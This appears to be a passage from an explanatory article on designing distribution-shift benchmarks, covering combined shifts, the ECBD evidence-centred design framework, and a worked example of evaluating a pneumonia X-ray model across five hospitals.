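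Testing one shift at a time would miss how shifts combine. Rare values and missing values lowered accuracy more together than either did alone. But when the training data already contained a spurious correlation, adding another shift lowered accuracy hardly any further. Adding up the drops from separate tests would therefore overestimate the damage from a combination that includes a strong spurious correlation. However, the designers set the correlation at 99%, and a weaker one might not have this effect. The comparison also relies mainly on two datasets, one of simple shapes and one of celebrity faces.

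Including real datasets shows which conclusions from the controlled ones carry over:

| Model | Controlled data, trained from scratch | Real data, trained from scratch | Controlled data, pretrained | Real data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 53.9% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-18 with altered training images (average of four methods) | 69.8% | 51.2% | 83.7% | 68.3% |

The paper concludes that simple alterations to the training images work best overall on both kinds of data. But for networks trained from scratch, this is true only of the controlled data. The alterations lowered their accuracy on the real data by almost 3 points.

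The researchers also tested models such as CLIP and GPT-4o without training them on any of the datasets. These models averaged 82.3% on the controlled data and 32.2% on the real data. Much of that difference must come from the tasks, since naming an animal species is harder than telling a square from a heart. Even on the controlled data, the scores depend partly on how the researchers phrased the question. Rewording it changed one model's accuracy on simple shapes by 37 points.

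### Starting from the intended claim

Benchmark designers can decide which compromises to accept by first stating what a score should mean. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) applies evidence-centred design, a method from educational testing, to this task. Designers begin by stating which systems the benchmark is for, who will use it and how they should interpret the results. They then make five groups of decisions, and for each they describe the choice, justify it by the intended use and provide evidence that it works.

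The table lists the five groups, with problems the researchers found in three language benchmarks: SuperGLUE, HELM and BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions).

| Part of the design | What the designers decide | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the benchmark measures | SuperGLUE's makers treat causal reasoning as part of language understanding without explaining the connection |
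| Content | Which test items could provide evidence of it | HELM's makers reuse BoolQ to measure social bias without showing that it can |
| Adaptation | How models are prepared for the test | BoolQ's makers don't specify this, so users may prepare models differently |
| Assembly | Which of the available items to use | HELM uses up to 1,000 items per dataset, but its makers don't describe how they picked them |
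| Evidence | How to score answers and combine the scores | All three teams justify their metrics mainly by common practice |

The same questions apply to distribution shift. A random choice of breeds is easy to justify if BREEDS is meant to test whether a model can recognise new kinds of familiar objects. But if it is meant to predict how an app will perform for dog owners, the designers would need evidence that the breeds left out of training resemble those that app developers tend to miss.

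The procedure takes time and money, and Liu, Blodgett and colleagues warn that designers could treat it as a checklist. The researchers applied it to existing benchmarks and did not test whether it leads people to build better ones.

### A chest X-ray model, five hospitals and a small budget

Suppose a team has chest X-rays from five hospitals and is developing a model to detect pneumonia. It wants evidence that, at a sixth hospital similar to these five, the model will find at least 80% of pneumonia cases in adults and wrongly flag no more than 10% of other patients. Each choice below follows from that claim.

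**Splits.** The claim is about a new hospital, so the team trains five models, each on four of the five hospitals, and tests each on the hospital left out. It also trains a sixth model on all five. The test patients come from the most recent year at each hospital, and no model trains on any of their X-rays. Testing the sixth model on these same patients gives a mixed-to-test comparison for every hospital with only one extra model. With three random seeds per model, the team needs 18 training runs.

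*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* shows why the sixth model is worth having. A pneumonia model trained on two American X-ray collections had an AUC of 0.72 on a collection from outside the United States. When the training data also included images from that collection, the AUC was 0.81. The same study predicted deaths in intensive care and held out hospitals in the American South, whose patients seemed the most distinctive. A model trained on other regions did as well there as one trained in the South (0.88 and 0.85), so the intended shift had little effect. Without such a comparison, the team could conclude that a model is robust when the test was just easy.

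The team uses ERM, since none of the seven specialised methods in that study consistently beat it on X-rays. The team chooses ERM's settings using other patients from the training hospitals. Reserving a whole hospital to choose them would use up a fifth of the team's evidence, and in the study this gave ERM a slightly lower AUC for pneumonia (0.70 against 0.72, well within the noise).

Radiologists' time is probably the largest expense. The team uses the original X-ray reports to pick candidates, and radiologists then confirm 100 X-rays with pneumonia and 300 without at each hospital, or 2,000 in all. If the model finds 80% of the cases at one hospital, the standard error of that figure is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points.

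The main metrics are the share of pneumonia cases found and the share of other patients wrongly flagged. The team fixes the cut-off in advance using data from the training hospitals, because a new hospital will have no labelled data for adjusting it. It also reports the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

A quarter of these test X-rays show pneumonia, far more than in practice, so the team has to recalculate how often the model's flags would be right. In the four collections used in the clinical study, between 1.3% and 7.4% of X-rays were labeled as pneumonia. If a model finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, 39% of its flags would be right at the higher rate, but only 9% at the lower one.

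**Corruptions.** Following Laugros and colleagues, the team picks one corruption from each category that makes sense for X-rays: motion blur, grain, low contrast and an off-centre picture. Colour changes and snow are irrelevant. The team applies each corruption at two severities, and a radiologist checks a sample to make sure the pneumonia is still visible. This produces 16,000 test images without new labels or training. The team should leave out alterations it used in training, such as small rotations.

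The team uses these results to investigate failures, but not as evidence for the claim. For example, if the model does badly at one hospital and is also sensitive to low contrast, the team can check whether that hospital's images have less contrast.

The team can also use the hospitals' records to check whether the model relies on a shortcut. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to stand, so a model might learn to associate images from those machines with pneumonia. The team therefore reports how many cases the model misses on fixed machines and how many false alarms it raises on portable ones. The clinical study created a shortcut by removing patients so that pneumonia was more common among men in the training data but equally common in both sexes in the test data. ERM's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.64, though the smaller number of training images may explain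 some of that drop.

The team publishes the results for each hospital with error bars, along with those of the sixth model. Even if the model were equally good everywhere, chance alone would put the lowest of the five hospital results about 4.7 points below the true value on average, because the expected minimum of five random draws is 1.16 standard errors below the mean.

The range for a new hospital is also wide. If the five results had a standard deviation of 5 points, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital would extend 2.78 × 5 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 15 points, in each direction. An average of 85% would therefore not support the claim that the next hospital will reach 80%.

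Even good results wouldn't show how the model would perform in a children's hospital, in a country with different equipment or after a change in scanners. They also wouldn't show whether doctors would act on the flags or whether patients would benefit. Because the team finds its cases through the original reports, the suite contains few patients whose pneumonia the doctors missed, and these may be the patients a model could help most. If the team deploys the sixth model, it will be using the only one it hasn't tested at an unseen hospital.
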